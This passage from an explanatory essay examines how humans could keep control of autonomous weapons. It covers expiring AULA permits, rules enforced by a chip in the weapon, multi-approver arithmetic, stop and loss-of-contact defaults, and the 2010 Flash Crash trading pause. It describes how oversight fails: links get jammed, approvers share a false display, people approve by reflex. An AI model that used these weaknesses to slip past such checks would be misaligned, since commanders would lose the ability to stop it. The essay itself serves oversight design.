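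Narrower permits leave less room for initiative. Under a permit with a hard 5% limit, the evacuation vehicle would have had to wait at the fallen tree. Narrowing a permit also does not correct errors in it. If the commander wrongly identifies a school as a barracks in the order, every permit below will repeat the mistake.

War also removes one of the system's main safeguards. In business, the other party can enforce the permit, as when a bank refuses a payment from a machine whose authority has expired. The target of an attack has no such power, so Blycha and colleagues would put the rules on a dedicated chip in the weapon that checks each action before the weapon performs it, with or without a radio link. Faulty software should be less able to bypass the rules this way, but the chip does not constrain weapons built without it.

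Permits would also expire, which limits the damage when a commander revokes one but the message cannot get through. The right period is hard to choose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone flies at 100 km/h and needs a new permit every ten minutes. If the commander cancels the mission while the enemy is jamming the link, the drone could still fly almost 17 km and attack something on the way. With a one-minute permit, it would fly less than 2 km, but the enemy could stop every such drone by jamming the link for a minute.

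### How many approvers?

AULA would also let a commander require more than one person to consent to certain kinds of attack, for example the commander and a legal officer. Each officer's system would supply part of a digital key, so one person or one hacked computer could not release the weapon alone. The nuclear two-person rule works on the same principle.

A simple illustration shows what extra approvers achieve. Suppose each approver wrongly approves 10% of bad actions and, through absence or bad judgment, fails to approve 5% of good ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. If all three must agree:

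Bad actions approved: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Good actions approved: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 85.7%

If any two of the three are enough:

Bad actions approved: (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Good actions approved: (3 × 0.95² × 0.05) + 0.95³ ≈ 99.3%

Now drop the assumption of independence. In 5% of bad cases, all the approvers see the same false display and approve, and in the other 95% they judge independently as before. If two people must agree, the share of bad actions they approve is:

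0.05 + (0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 6%

| Who must approve | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved, independent errors | Bad actions approved, shared false display |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 95% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Both of two | 90.3% | 1% | 6.0% |
| All of three | 85.7% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

If 50 of 1,000 proposed actions are bad and errors are independent, requiring all three to agree would almost certainly stop every bad action, but it would also block about 135 good ones. Requiring any two of the three to agree would let one or two bad actions through and block about seven good ones. Many people would accept the stricter rule for a nuclear first strike, but it would be a disaster for a battery under missile attack. Even the looser rule works only if there is time to ask more than one person.

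With the shared false display, adding people soon stops helping. A third required approver lowers the rate of bad approvals only from 6% to 5.1%, and no number of approvers can bring it below 5%. Separate evidence helps much more. If there are two approvers, and the second has a source that the false display does not affect, the rate is:

(0.05 × 0.1) + (0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 1.5%

Nobody has published the real rates for any weapon. But two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile, and crews of two made as many errors as individuals in simulated flights, which suggests that shared mistakes are common enough to matter. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose spreading their checks across different kinds of software and different organisations.

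AULA would record who approved an action and carry out only the exact action that person saw, but the proposal acknowledges that this can't stop people from approving by reflex. If too many requests arrived, AULA could narrow the machine's permission or require a second approver. Narrowing the permission should reduce the number of risky requests, whereas adding an approver could just mean that two tired people review the same requests.

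### What a stop needs

A stop must be fast enough. It also needs a named person with the authority to use it, a working communications link, a safe state for the system to stop in, and a default action if contact is lost.

Whoever holds the power to stop a system must know they have it and be free to use it without asking permission. According to Blycha and colleagues, Australian defence policy requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI. This is a start, but the officer accountable for a system may not be the person watching it. Devitt warns that people who can't keep up with a machine may avoid intervening for fear of blame, even when things seem to be going badly. An army that wants its operators to use the stop should probably not punish them for reasonable false alarms.

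In AULA, revoking a weapon's permit stops the hardware, but only once the weapon receives the message. The communications link therefore has to work when the weapon needs to be stopped, which is also when an enemy is most likely to attack the link.

A ground vehicle can usually halt safely, and a drone may be able to land or fly home, but an aircraft that switches off in flight will crash, possibly onto someone. Safety also depends on who is at risk. Putting a Patriot battery's launchers on standby keeps passing aircraft safe but endangers the soldiers the battery is supposed to protect.

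### Stopping or continuing by default

Someone must decide beforehand what a machine will do when it loses contact. In a fictional exercise by Blycha and colleagues, a search-and-rescue drone flies into mountains where its commander expects the link to drop. The drone continues under the rules stored on its chip but has no authority beyond the mission plan. The evacuation vehicle, by contrast, gained autonomy when it lost contact. Hepworth and colleagues call this a "failsafe-mode action at a higher level of autonomy", although engineers normally use "fail-safe" for a system that becomes harmless when something breaks.

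| What has lost contact | Risk of stopping | Risk of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| A drone hunting for rocket launchers | The launchers escape and fire | It attacks after the situation has changed |
| A vehicle carrying a casualty | The casualty dies on the way | It takes a route the commander would have forbidden |
| A battery defending a base | Missiles hit the base | It shoots down a friendly aircraft |
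| Nuclear forces | An enemy prevents retaliation by cutting communications | A false alarm and a broken link start a nuclear war |

Stopping seems the better default for most attacking weapons, because forces can often find a missed target again but cannot undo a mistaken strike. But an enemy can then stop the weapons by jamming them. Continuing makes more sense where inaction kills people, as with the casualty or the base. Eisenhower's predelegation also continued by default, since commanders gained authority when they lost contact with the President.

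One machine can have different defaults for different functions. If the evacuation vehicle carried a gun, the commander could let it keep driving but not fire if it lost contact.

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* proposes that weapons should by default require a high level of human control over choosing and attacking targets. Only an international agreement could allow less, for a specific weapon and use, so armies could not set the level themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who wrote the paper, want a human to remain the "fail-safe actor", someone who can keep a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack.

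This would prevent a government from granting itself exceptions in a hurry. But if the agreement had to come from the Geneva talks, it could take many years. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that nobody in international forums has challenged the autonomy of Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. Under their rule, even such a system would need other states' agreement to operate with less human control.

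### The five-second pause of 2010

The trading halt during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented automatic stop. US share prices plunged that afternoon and recovered much of the loss within minutes. Some of the pressure came from one seller's program, which sold about $1.9 billion of E-Minis in 13 minutes. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index and trade on an exchange run by CME Group. According to CME's Senate testimony (Duffy, 2010), the price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second. A human supervisor could hardly have noticed the fall in that time, let alone decided what to do, but the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m.

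Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' finding that selling pressure eased during the pause, buyers became more interested and prices stabilised when trading resumed. CME Group (2010) says that traders used the time to enter, change and cancel orders. CME had a reason to praise its own safeguard, but slides from the SEC (2010), which regulates the US stock market, also show the rebound beginning with the pause. This was a single event, and nobody can know what prices would have done without the pause.

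The exchange met the requirements for a working stop unusually well. The exchange itself had the power to stop trading, every order passed through its computers, a market can pause for five seconds without much harm, and trading restarted automatically.

But the pause stopped only one market. The selling program carried on until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and a second crisis, in individual shares, began at about 2:45. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June regulators approved another kind of halt, which stops trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. An advisory committee thought that the CME pause had worked well but that five seconds might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

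The analogy with war fails in several ways. The exchange could stop both buyers and sellers, while an army can stop only its own weapons, and the enemy may use the pause to attack. An enemy who knew what triggered a pause would also try to cause one. Exchanges can cancel some absurd trades afterwards, but the damage done by a weapon can't be reversed.

A military pause would also need a trigger. A computer can easily measure a collapsing price, but a mistaken attack may look like a success. After the Patriots shot down Lieutenant White's jet, the screens reportedly showed a destroyed missile, so a pause that relied on those screens would not have started.

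The idea transfers best to planned attacks by forces that are not under fire. Software could hold back a list of targets if staff began approving targets much faster than usual, or if many of the records on those targets were years old. The hold would have to last hours rather than seconds, and someone would have to use the time to check the list.

### What anyone has tested

None of the four papers that propose these designs reports a test on a real weapon. Australia had not adopted Devitt's proposed directive when she used it as a case study. Hepworth and colleagues describe their vehicle as fictional. Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and keep some of their methods secret, so outsiders could not test the full system.

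AULA is the furthest along. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm AI agents cause under AULA and under existing controls. The results are not yet available. They describe their claims about preventing failures as design claims that still need a formal specification and an explicit account of how an attacker might defeat the system. They have left autonomous weapons for a later paper.

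Some of the proposed mechanisms have a longer record of use. Nuclear forces have used two-person control for decades, and ordinary computer security already relies on limited permits that expire. The trading pause worked in a real crisis. This record makes the mechanisms credible but does not show how officers would use them in combat.

A useful trial would put officers in a simulated battle, cut their communication links and feed them false data. Devitt describes experimental war-game software that can already delay messages and make sensors less accurate. Researchers could give one group a detailed directive and another a statement of intent, then change the situation halfway through. They could count the bad attacks each group let through and the good ones it blocked. They should also give some approvers a separate source of information, to see whether it helps as much as the arithmetic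 implies.
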